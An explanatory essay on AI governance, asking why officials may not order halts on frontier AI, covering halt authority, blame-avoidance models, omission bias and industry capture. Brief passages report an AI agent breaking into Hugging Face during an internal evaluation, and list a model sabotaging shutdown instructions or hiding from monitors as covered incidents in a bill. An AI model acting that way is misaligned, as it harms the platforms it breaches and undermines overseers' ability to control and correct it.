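# Why officials may not order a halt on frontier AI: blame, incentives and industry pressure

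## What a halt is and who could order one

A halt on frontier AI is a compulsory stop to training, releasing or running the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. "Frontier AI" covers both those models and the work of building them. The models are general-purpose because a single one can write software, summarise a contract and search a computer network for weaknesses. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a government could order one or all of these companies to halt.

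When an official orders a halt, everyone can see the harm it causes. Customers lose a service, a company loses revenue, and a rival, perhaps a foreign one, gets time to catch up. If the official was right about the danger, the disaster never happens, so nobody sees it. Harm that would have happened without the intervention is usually called counterfactual harm.

People disagree about whether this imbalance leads officials to withhold halts that they ought to order. Some think fear of blame holds officials back, while others attribute the reluctance mainly to industry pressure. Critics of both views think either that officials stop things too readily or that an official who holds back is often just showing sound judgement. These views are easier to weigh if we know exactly what the official would be stopping and who has halt authority, the legal power to stop it.

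### Three kinds of halt

An official could intervene at several points in the development and use of an AI model. A developer first trains the model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the billions of numbers ("weights") that determine how the model behaves. The developer then tests the model, uses it in-house and releases it, usually as an online service, with the weights kept on the company's own machines.

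The mildest step is to withdraw a model already on the market. Users notice within hours, but the company still has the weights and can restore the service, so the official can undo a mistake fairly easily. Withdrawal works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, since copies survive on other people's computers. It also doesn't affect models that a company has not yet released, which can also cause harm. In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

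An order to stop one company's training takes effect earlier, before a product is released. The public loses only a product it might have had next year, so the complaints come mainly from the company, its investors and its staff. Such an order may be enough to prevent harm if the danger comes from that company's carelessness. But if the danger comes from methods that every leading developer uses, the others will carry on and the same danger will arise a few months later.

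Stopping all frontier development deals with that problem but has far greater drawbacks. Every leading company loses at once, as does everyone who invested expecting better models. The official would also need a way to detect cheating, and would have no direct power over developers abroad.

### The official's four possible outcomes

When an official decides whether to order one of these halts, there are four possible outcomes, depending on the decision and on whether the danger is real. The danger is "real" if serious harm would have followed had the official done nothing. The table shows what the public sees afterwards in each case.

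| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Products or projects stop. Companies and customers lose money. No disaster follows. | Products or projects stop. Companies and customers lose money. No disaster follows. |
| **No halt** | Development goes on and a disaster follows. People ask who knew, and why nobody acted. | Development goes on and no disaster follows. Few people learn that anyone considered a halt. |

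The two cells in the upper row are identical, so after a halt people observe the same costs and the same calm whether or not the danger was real. Suppose they start out thinking the danger is real with probability *p*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives a new probability of *p* × 1 / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1), which is just *p*. Those who thought the halt foolish still think so, and the official has no evidence with which to change their minds. In the lower row, people do learn from events: a disaster shows that the danger was real, and each quiet year makes it look less likely.

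A halt can also be right when the danger turns out not to have been real. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of 100 units of harm, and a halt that would prevent it does 5 units of harm itself. The expected harm without a halt is 10 units, so the halt is worth ordering, even though nine out of ten such halts would prevent nothing. A historian who knew what would have happened without the halts would put most of these sound decisions in the right-hand column, along with the blunders.

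Observers can sometimes tell the upper cells apart. An incident before the halt may already have hurt people. Investigators may examine the stopped model and find that it could do what the official feared. Or another developer may run a similar model, with visible results. That last kind of evidence can support the case for the halt or undermine it, because a rival's model that does no harm makes the halt look needless. It is also scarcest where the stakes are highest. Withdrawing one company's model leaves other models to compare it with, while a successful stop to all frontier development leaves almost none.

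### Who can order a halt in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so a US official who wants a halt has to find the power in a statute written for something else. The one officials have used is export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The Secretary of Commerce, or an official acting for the secretary, signs such an order. In June 2026 the department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls can therefore force a company to withdraw a model, but Congress designed them to govern transfers to foreigners, and they give no obvious basis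 for telling an American company to stop training a model at home.

The main federal policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in stages. First, agencies build a classified test of AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators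 of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. The NSA director can therefore put a model in a category but cannot keep it off the market, and if the director does nothing, the release goes ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers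 unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still turn to export controls that same month.

It is harder to tell how voluntary the review is in practice. The agencies had until 1 August to design it, and a week after that date *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of its details remained confidential. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the law and security journal Lawfare, called it a "de facto" licensing system. The unknowns it listed include which models the framework covers and who has access to the document.

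A voluntary review can work like a licence if companies expect trouble when they skip it, and by then every developer had seen what the Commerce Department could do to a released model. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the Anthropic suspension affects industry compliance. If officials do use the review this way, some halts may happen without an order, because a company would delay a release after a private conversation and no official would sign anything.

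The White House has since added to these arrangements but, by its own account, has not moved towards compulsion. On 29 September it announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A week later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Clayton has 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings are due in early 2027.

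The European Union has the clearest written power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission decides as an institution, and its AI Office does the technical work. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments in place of a recall. The power covers supply to the European market, so the Commission could take a model away from European users but could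 not use Article 93 to stop a training run in California.

That leaves the people who run the companies, who can stop their own work at any time without a statute. Some have promised to do so under certain conditions. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which has collected the pledges, Meta said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic undertook in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office, which is arguing for a ban, says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these pledges. A voluntary pause is not a halt in the sense used here, because nobody can compel it and the same executives can end it.

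### The proposals and who would sign

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, states who would order a halt more clearly than any other pending proposal. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could tell a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The bill applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to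 reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The condition for acting matters more than the penalties. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires the secretary to determine that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. Such incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its activity from a monitoring system. In most of these cases the secretary could point to an event, and so would avoid the worst of the problem in the upper row of the table. However, the secretary could not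 act on a warning alone.

The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which came to light days before the bill was introduced. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January; otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

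In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026) described the terms in mid-September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on Reuters reporting. Developers would have a duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests, so no official could be named as the one who would sign a block. An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would instead forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

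The most sweeping proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, usually called the Ban Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported its announcement on 3 September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

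Congress would impose this halt by statute, so no official would have to sign it. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to resume work. That secretary would also decide what counts as "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The ban might cover more than its name suggests, because the summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. In November the bill was gaining support among House Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, though Wilkins thought it unclear whether the party's moderates would back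 it.

California may move sooner. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, released on 18 November, include the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Such a cap would partly halt development, which neither export controls nor the Lieu bill provides for. The shutdown power would apply after a company has refused to contain a system that has gone wrong (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*).

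These recommendations are not yet binding. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Federal law could still prevent this, since the Senate draft, as reported in September, would override state AI laws. California's legislators would also have to decide who can order a shutdown, because the governor's announcement gives the power to "the state" without naming an office. It could plausibly go to the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the report, the Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted, or the governor.

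## The view that fear of blame makes officials hold back

An official who halts frontier AI can expect complaints immediately, while one who lets development continue will hear them only if a disaster follows and somebody traces it back to that decision. People who hold the blame view think this difference, the blame asymmetry, is enough to stop an official from ordering a halt that would do more good than harm, even if the official is honest, well informed and privately convinced of the danger.

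The idea is much older than frontier AI. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a policy takes ten dollars from one voter and gives ten to another, the first will remember it longer.

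This bias works strongly against halts. Customers who lose a service and investors who lose money know that the halt hurt them. The people it saves from a disaster don't know they have benefited, so they give the official no credit to offset the others' anger. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about the captain of the Titanic, whom everyone blames for hitting the iceberg but few would have praised for missing it.

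Politicians who mainly want to avoid blame also behave differently from those who mainly want good policy. Weaver's examples include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. An official worried about frontier AI could do any of these without deciding against a halt, for example by not requesting the assessment that would raise the question, referring the matter to another agency, or waiting until public opinion had turned and then loudly supporting a halt.

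### Where blame lands

Hood (2011), in *The Blame Game*, treats blame as a combination of two perceptions, that a harm could have been avoided and that a particular person or body was responsible for it.

A halt meets both conditions. The lost service is a harm that the official could have avoided by not signing the order, and the signature shows who was responsible. If the official does not order a halt and a disaster follows, both conditions can be disputed. Critics have to show that a halt would have prevented the disaster, which is difficult if a rival had a similar model. They also have to justify singling out the official rather than the developer that built the model, the criminals who may have misused it, the other agencies that saw the same reports, or the Congress that passed no law. A US official could add, truthfully, that no statute gave anyone a clear power to stop a training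 run.

Hood sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies concern what officials say, such as excuses, spin and well-timed announcements. Agency strategies divide up responsibility so that blame falls on somebody else. With policy strategies, officials choose procedures that leave them little to answer for, such as following a standard routine instead of using their own judgement. The voluntary review of frontier models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could work as an agency strategy, whether or not anyone intended it to, because it spreads the work over several agencies and leaves the decision to release with the company. A fixed test could work as a policy strategy, because if a model passed and later did great harm, the official could say that they had followed the procedure.

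Hood sees some good in blame, since it can help establish who is responsible for what. An official who was certain to be blamed for a disaster would have a strong reason to prevent one. The blame view therefore depends on how the blame for ordering a halt compares with the blame for failing to prevent a disaster.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a halt costs society *C* = 50 units, a disaster would do *H* = 10,000 units of harm, and a halt would certainly prevent it. If the danger is real with probability *p*, the halt prevents *pH* units of harm on average. The halt is therefore worth ordering for society when *pH* exceeds *C*, which happens when *p* is above *C*/*H*, or 0.5 per cent.

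Now suppose an official cares only about blame. A halt brings *c* = 10 units of blame whether or not the danger was real, because the public sees the same costs and the same calm in both cases (see the table of four outcomes). A disaster brings *b* = 100 units, but the chance that this blame reaches the official is only *a* = 0.4. Doing nothing therefore brings expected blame of *pab*, or 40*p*. The official orders a halt when 40*p* exceeds 10, which means *p* must exceed *c*/(*ab*), or 25 per cent.

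For any probability between 0.5 and 25 per cent, this official does not order a halt, even though society should want one. At 10 per cent, the expected harm is 1,000 units, twenty times the loss from the halt, but the official expects 4 units of blame for doing nothing and 10 for ordering the halt.

A wide gap would remain even if the official were certain to be blamed for a disaster. With *a* = 1 the threshold is still 10 per cent, because the disaster brings only ten times as much blame as the halt, though it does 200 times as much harm. Such a difference seems realistic for very large disasters, since an official can lose a job and a reputation only once, however many people die. The chance of escaping blame raises the threshold from 10 to 25 per cent.

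Evidence that emerges after a halt could make officials more willing to order one. Suppose that if the danger was real, somebody proves it with probability *r* = 0.5. The official then escapes the blame for halting and earns *g* = 20 units of credit. The halt now has an expected benefit of *pr*(*c* + *g*), against blame of *c*. The threshold becomes *c*/(*ab* + *r*(*c* + *g*)), or 10/55, about 18 per cent. The improvement is modest, though the help looks generous, because the official gets the credit only if the danger turns out to be real.

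The proof also has to convince the public, which may take much longer than convincing specialists. Marginal Revolution mentions a critic who cited 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Those warnings had led governments to phase out the chemicals responsible, which is one reason the predicted harm did not happen.

The example changes most if the disaster would come after the official had left office, so that *a* falls to 0.05. Even if disaster were certain, the official would expect only 5 units of blame for doing nothing, against 10 for halting, and so would never halt without the prospect of later proof. With the even chance of later proof, the threshold for halting is 10/20, or 50 per cent. If the disaster would leave no one to assign blame, the official would likewise never halt without the prospect of later proof.

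| Chance that blame for a disaster reaches the official | Threshold without later proof | Threshold with an even chance of later proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.05 | Never halts | 50% |

Society's threshold is 0.5 per cent in every cell. The 50 per cent figure is also optimistic, since it assumes that the proof comes in time to help the official. If the proof would come as late as the disaster, the official should discount it just as heavily. With *r* also set to 0.05, the official again never halts.

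### Why voters might punish a justified halt

The example assumes that a halt brings blame, but it is not obvious why sensible voters would blame an official for protecting them. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which fully rational voters do so.

Voters in this model see how much the incumbent spends on preventing a disaster, whether the disaster happens, and what relief follows. They don't know how likely the disaster was or whether the incumbent is corrupt. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, explains why not knowing about corruption matters. Corrupt politicians can profit privately from prevention projects, so they would fund them even when the projects do nothing for voters. Prevention spending is therefore a sign to voters that the incumbent may be corrupt.

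Suppose, for example, that 20 in every 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention, while the 80 honest ones spend only when the danger justifies it, which is 30 per cent of the time. Then 20 corrupt and 24 honest politicians spend, so about 45 per cent of the spenders are corrupt. A challenger has only a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, so a voter who sees the incumbent spend does better to choose the challenger. Honest incumbents who foresee this may spend less often, which would make anyone who still spends seem even more likely to be corrupt.

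In the resulting equilibrium, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Voters would like an honest incumbent to spend more, but they cannot tell an honest spender from a corrupt one.

People could suspect an official who orders a halt of several motives, though money is not the main worry. Stopping one company's model helps its competitors, and the official might also be punishing a political opponent or trying to enlarge an agency. If the evidence of danger is classified, the public can't rule these motives out, even when the official has good reasons. A halt on every company at once would be harder to explain as a favour to one of them, but it would cost far more.

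Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, tested whether people notice suspect motives of this kind. Participants played a game for real money in which citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster. Leaders knew the true cost of prevention and could exaggerate it to the citizens. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, citizens trusted leaders less, and paid less towards prevention, when the leaders stood to gain from exaggerating. The experiment involved only thirty students. Hartmann's much larger survey experiment in Malawi found no evidence that corruption explained voters' doubts about disaster preparedness, so suspicion of leaders' motives may not have this effect everywhere.

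Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model how officials can do too little to prevent a crisis without being corrupt. A policymaker who wants to keep their job must choose between preparing for a crisis and doing work that is useful if no crisis comes. The policymaker answers to a principal, such as the voters or a president, who can't observe the policymaker's ability or actions and so judges ability by results. If the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker doesn't prepare for it, even when it would be catastrophic and the principal would want preparation.

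Suppose, to use invented figures again, that the chance of a crisis is 1 per cent. Preparing for it would raise the policymaker's chance of surviving in office after a crisis from zero to 80 per cent. The same effort spent on everyday work would raise the chance of survival in a year without a crisis from 60 to 65 per cent. Preparation then adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of keeping the job, while everyday work adds almost 5, regardless of how many people the crisis would kill.

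This model describes the preparation for a halt better than the halt itself, which is a public act. Officials first have to recruit people who can test frontier AI systems, get access to those systems, and draft an order that would survive in court. Few outsiders notice whether anyone has done this work. An official who has neglected it may later hold back in good faith because they lack evidence.

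### When the public never learns whether the danger was real

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters punish prevention because they suspect the official who orders it. A third model shows that it makes a great difference whether voters give an official the benefit of the doubt. In *To Act or not to Act?*, Fishman and Klunover (2020) consider an incumbent who can take a costly public measure against a possible disaster. This is closer to a halt, because voters see the measure but, with probability *y*, never learn whether it was necessary.

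An incumbent who does nothing keeps the job if no disaster happens, which has probability 1 − *p*. One who acts keeps the job if it comes out that the danger was real, which has probability *p*(1 − *y*). If the truth stays hidden, whether the incumbent who acted keeps the job depends on the voters. If they give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt, the chance of keeping the job after acting rises to *p*(1 − *y*) + *y*. This is greater than 1 − *p*, and so the incumbent acts, when *p* is above (1 − *y*)/(2 − *y*). If voters instead punish every unproven measure, *p* has to be above 1/(2 − *y*).

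| Chance that the truth stays hidden | Threshold if voters give the benefit of the doubt | Threshold if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

When voters never learn whether action was needed, an incumbent they trust will act on almost any risk, while one they distrust will act only if disaster is certain. So, contrary to the simplest version of the blame view, hidden success doesn't by itself deter officials from acting. It can even encourage them, because nobody can prove that they overreacted.

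This kind of trust can be reasonable. In the model, a competent incumbent knows the true risk and acts only when it is fairly high, so voters can treat the decision to act as evidence of danger. People can't tell from the calm after a halt whether the danger was real, but they may learn something from the order itself if they believe the official knew more than they did. Assigning 10 units of blame to every unproven halt in the worked example meant assuming that they don't believe this. Fishman and Klunover find that voters may withhold the benefit of the doubt if they think an average risk doesn't justify action. Whether the public sees a halt on frontier AI this way is an empirical question.

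The problem can get worse if voters also consider what a decision reveals about the incumbent's competence. Incompetent incumbents know only the average risk, so they make the same choice every time. If they always acted, while competent ones acted only on high risks, acting would be a sign of incompetence and voters would reject anyone who acted. Fishman and Klunover show that this leaves only two equilibria, one in which every incumbent acts and one in which none does. In both, competent incumbents ignore what they know about the risk. An official in the second equilibrium would not order a halt, however alarming the classified evidence was.

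### Omission bias

The voters in these models work out probabilities correctly, but many real people judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but sometimes has fatal side effects. They asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which each person would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to give the child the best chance of living would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5 in 10,000. When the question was about supporting a law requiring vaccination, the average was about 5.8, which was not significantly different.

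In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so vaccinated children could still die of the flu. People now tolerated about 7 deaths in 10,000. A child's death is the same loss in both versions, but the vaccine causes it only in the version with side effects.

Ritov and Baron also found that people hold back when they know that information is missing. They told participants that only 100 children in every 10,000 were vulnerable to the side effects, and that no test was available to identify them. The overall risk was the same as before, but the tolerated death rate fell to about 4.5. They told a further 22 people that the test would have had to be done at birth, so waiting would not help them get the information. Eight of the 22 were still less willing to vaccinate than in the basic case, and only one was more willing. An official considering a halt is always missing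 information about what a model can do, and so may be tempted to wait for information that cannot yet be obtained by testing.

Later research supports the general finding. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, judgements of actions and omissions differed by a little under half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.45). If you drew one judgement of each kind at random, the harmful action would get the harsher one about 62 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be slight or quite large. Some of their tests also pointed to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, although the effect remained after most corrections for it.

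Omission bias was stronger in moral judgements and blame than in decisions. If that holds for halts, the bias influences them mainly by affecting how people judge officials, and less by affecting officials' choices directly.

There are reasons to be cautious about this research. Most of Ritov and Baron's participants showed no bias, and a minority pulled the averages down. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias. The evidence on people in official roles is also mixed. Ritov and Baron cite one earlier study in which people imagining themselves as public-health officials were as reluctant to act as those imagining themselves as patients. They cite another in which putting someone in a position of responsibility reversed the bias.

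Even at full strength, omission bias would explain only a small part of the gap in the worked example. People who accept at most 5.5 deaths to prevent 10 want benefits about 1.8 times as large as the harm. That ratio would raise society's threshold from 0.5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, far below the 25 per cent at which the official acts. Omission bias may help to explain why people are so ready to blame someone who acts, but the argument depends mainly on the official's career concerns.

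### What the argument depends on

Few officials care only about blame, as the one in the example has so far, and even a little concern for the public greatly lowers the threshold for a halt. Suppose the official gives each unit of harm to society, including harm from the halt, one-hundredth the weight of a unit of personal blame. Without later proof, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to (10 + 0.5)/(40 + 100), or 7.5 per cent. For a disaster that comes after the official has left, the threshold is (10 + 0.5)/(5 + 100), or 10 per cent, whereas an official who cared only about blame would never order a halt in that case.

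The claim that officials will never order a halt therefore holds only if they are almost indifferent to the disaster itself. The more moderate claim that they will order halts too late is much harder to dismiss, because even the official with a conscience waits until the danger is at least fifteen times as likely as it needs to be to justify a halt.

The argument also assumes that officials are punished for unpopular decisions, or at least think they will be. Cuts to welfare benefits are a standard example of a decision that politicians should fear. Yet Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, cites recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for such cuts. Those governments may have chosen cuts they could make without being punished.

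Officials can be deterred by fear of blame that would never come. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) cite evidence in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that US state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about disaster relief than about prevention. An official who made the same mistake about AI would hold back from ordering a halt for fear of blame from voters who might have approved of it.

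Many of the officials who could order a halt are not elected. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, answers to the president, who can read classified evidence and may judge a halt on better information than the public has. That should make a justified halt easier to defend inside the government. But a president who dislikes halts can also punish a secretary who orders one, without waiting for an election.

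Finally, a written warning from staff raises the chance that the official will be blamed if a disaster happens, because investigators will probably find it. In the original example, raising that chance from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 25 to 11 per cent. Officials know this too, and one who fears blame enough may prefer that nobody put the warning in writing.

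## The view that industry pressure makes officials hold back

Companies, like voters, can punish an official. A company whose model is halted knows who signed the order, already employs lawyers and lobbyists, and can keep up its complaint for years. People who hold the industry-pressure view think this organised pressure protects frontier development more than officials' fear of the public does. If they are right, an official might not order a halt even when most voters would welcome one.

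This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The broader definition fits halts better because companies can influence both the legislators who decide whether anyone has the authority to order a halt and the official who then decides whether to use it.

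### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Everyone who would benefit from a campaign benefits whether or not they helped pay for it, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign alone.

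In an invented example, suppose a halt would spare each of 300 million people $10 of expected harm, or $3 billion in all, and would cost five companies $400 million each, or $2 billion in all. The halt would be worth ordering. But a company would gain by spending up to $40 million to make the halt ten percentage points less likely, while a member of the public would gain by spending only up to $1 to make it ten points more likely.

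George Stigler, another economist, took the argument further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by treating regulation as something industries buy from politicians with votes and money. An industry might want a subsidy, fixed prices, or a barrier against new competitors. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States where farmers had many trucks tended to allow heavier ones.

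Under Stigler's theory, companies may support some kinds of regulation. The same developer might fight a halt but welcome a licensing system that newer rivals could not afford.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought industries win only some of the time. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few organised parties or are spread thinly over many people.

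| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse a public that would not organise itself |
| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics: the group that benefits usually gets its way | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

A halt on all frontier development is mostly entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies would lose heavily and everyone else would be slightly safer. It is also partly majoritarian, because so many people use AI models. A halt on one company is closer to interest-group politics, because its rivals would gain.

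Not ordering a halt is an example of client politics, because one company keeps its product while the public bears a risk that few people know about. The company may also be the only outside party in the discussion. Campaigns to regulate an industry for the public's benefit, known as entrepreneurial politics, usually succeed after a scandal or disaster, when the public is paying attention. A legislature might therefore create the power to order a halt while the public is alarmed, but an official might have to use it years later, when only the industry is still paying attention.

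### How a threat differs from a favour

In Stigler's account, politicians help groups that give them something in return. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) studies groups that offer nothing and instead punish politicians who act against them.

Dal Bó and Di Tella model a policymaker who wants to be re-elected and faces circumstances that vary at random. Without pressure groups, the wish for re-election is enough to make the policymaker choose good policy in every circumstance. When they add a group that can harass the policymaker, he or she chooses good policy in only some circumstances. They point out that honest and able leaders may therefore adopt bad policies, and that needed reforms may come late.

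The earlier worked example shows how this happens. The halt causes a loss of 50 units and has a chance *p* of preventing a loss of 10,000. This time, the official has ideal voters, who understand the risk and give one unit of support for every ten units of expected net benefit. Halting is then worth (10,000*p* − 50)/10, or 1,000*p* − 5, to the official, so the official's threshold for halting is 0.5 per cent, the same as society's.

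Suppose a company can do the official 20 units of damage through attack advertisements, lawsuits or a search through their private life. The official orders a halt only if 1,000*p* − 5 is more than 20, so *p* has to exceed 2.5 per cent. If the company can do 100 units of damage, the threshold is 10.5 per cent. These voters would never blame anyone for a justified halt, so the threat alone raises the threshold.

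A promised favour worth 20 units would raise the threshold by just as much, but it would cost the company more. If rewarding or punishing a legislator costs $2 million, and all 50 legislators voting on a bill do what the company wants, the company spends $100 million on promised rewards but nothing on threatened punishments. A threat also works on people who would refuse a bribe, and it is often legal, since anyone may fund an official's opponent.

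Once a halt is in force, however, punishing the official helps the company only if it gets the order reversed or frightens the next official, so a threat is most believable from a group that expects many such fights. Legislators are also safer if they defy a threat together, a protection that a secretary who signs a halt alone doesn't have. At $2 million each, a company with $20 million to spend can punish only ten of the 50 legislators. If all 50 defy it, each faces a one-in-five chance of 20 units of damage, or 4 units on average, which lowers the threshold to 0.9 per cent.

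In the model, the public wants to make harassment more expensive for these groups. Dal Bó and Di Tella add that voters may sensibly ignore bad press about a politician's personal life, because a smear that no longer loses votes is useless as a threat. They also argue that political parties can offer protection. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) later models groups that can use both bribes and punishment. There, the prospect of punishment does slower damage by making public office less attractive, so able people stay away. Governments that need AI experts to judge whether a halt is justified already have to compete with the companies to hire them.

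### Capture through information

A company may be able to discourage a halt without threatening anyone if officials depend on it to find out how dangerous a model is. *Law Proofing the Future* describes policymakers who recognise how little they know and turn to the people who know most, many of whom work for the dominant technology companies. Company experts can influence officials without lying, because they decide what to measure and which results to mention first. They may sincerely believe that their safeguards work.

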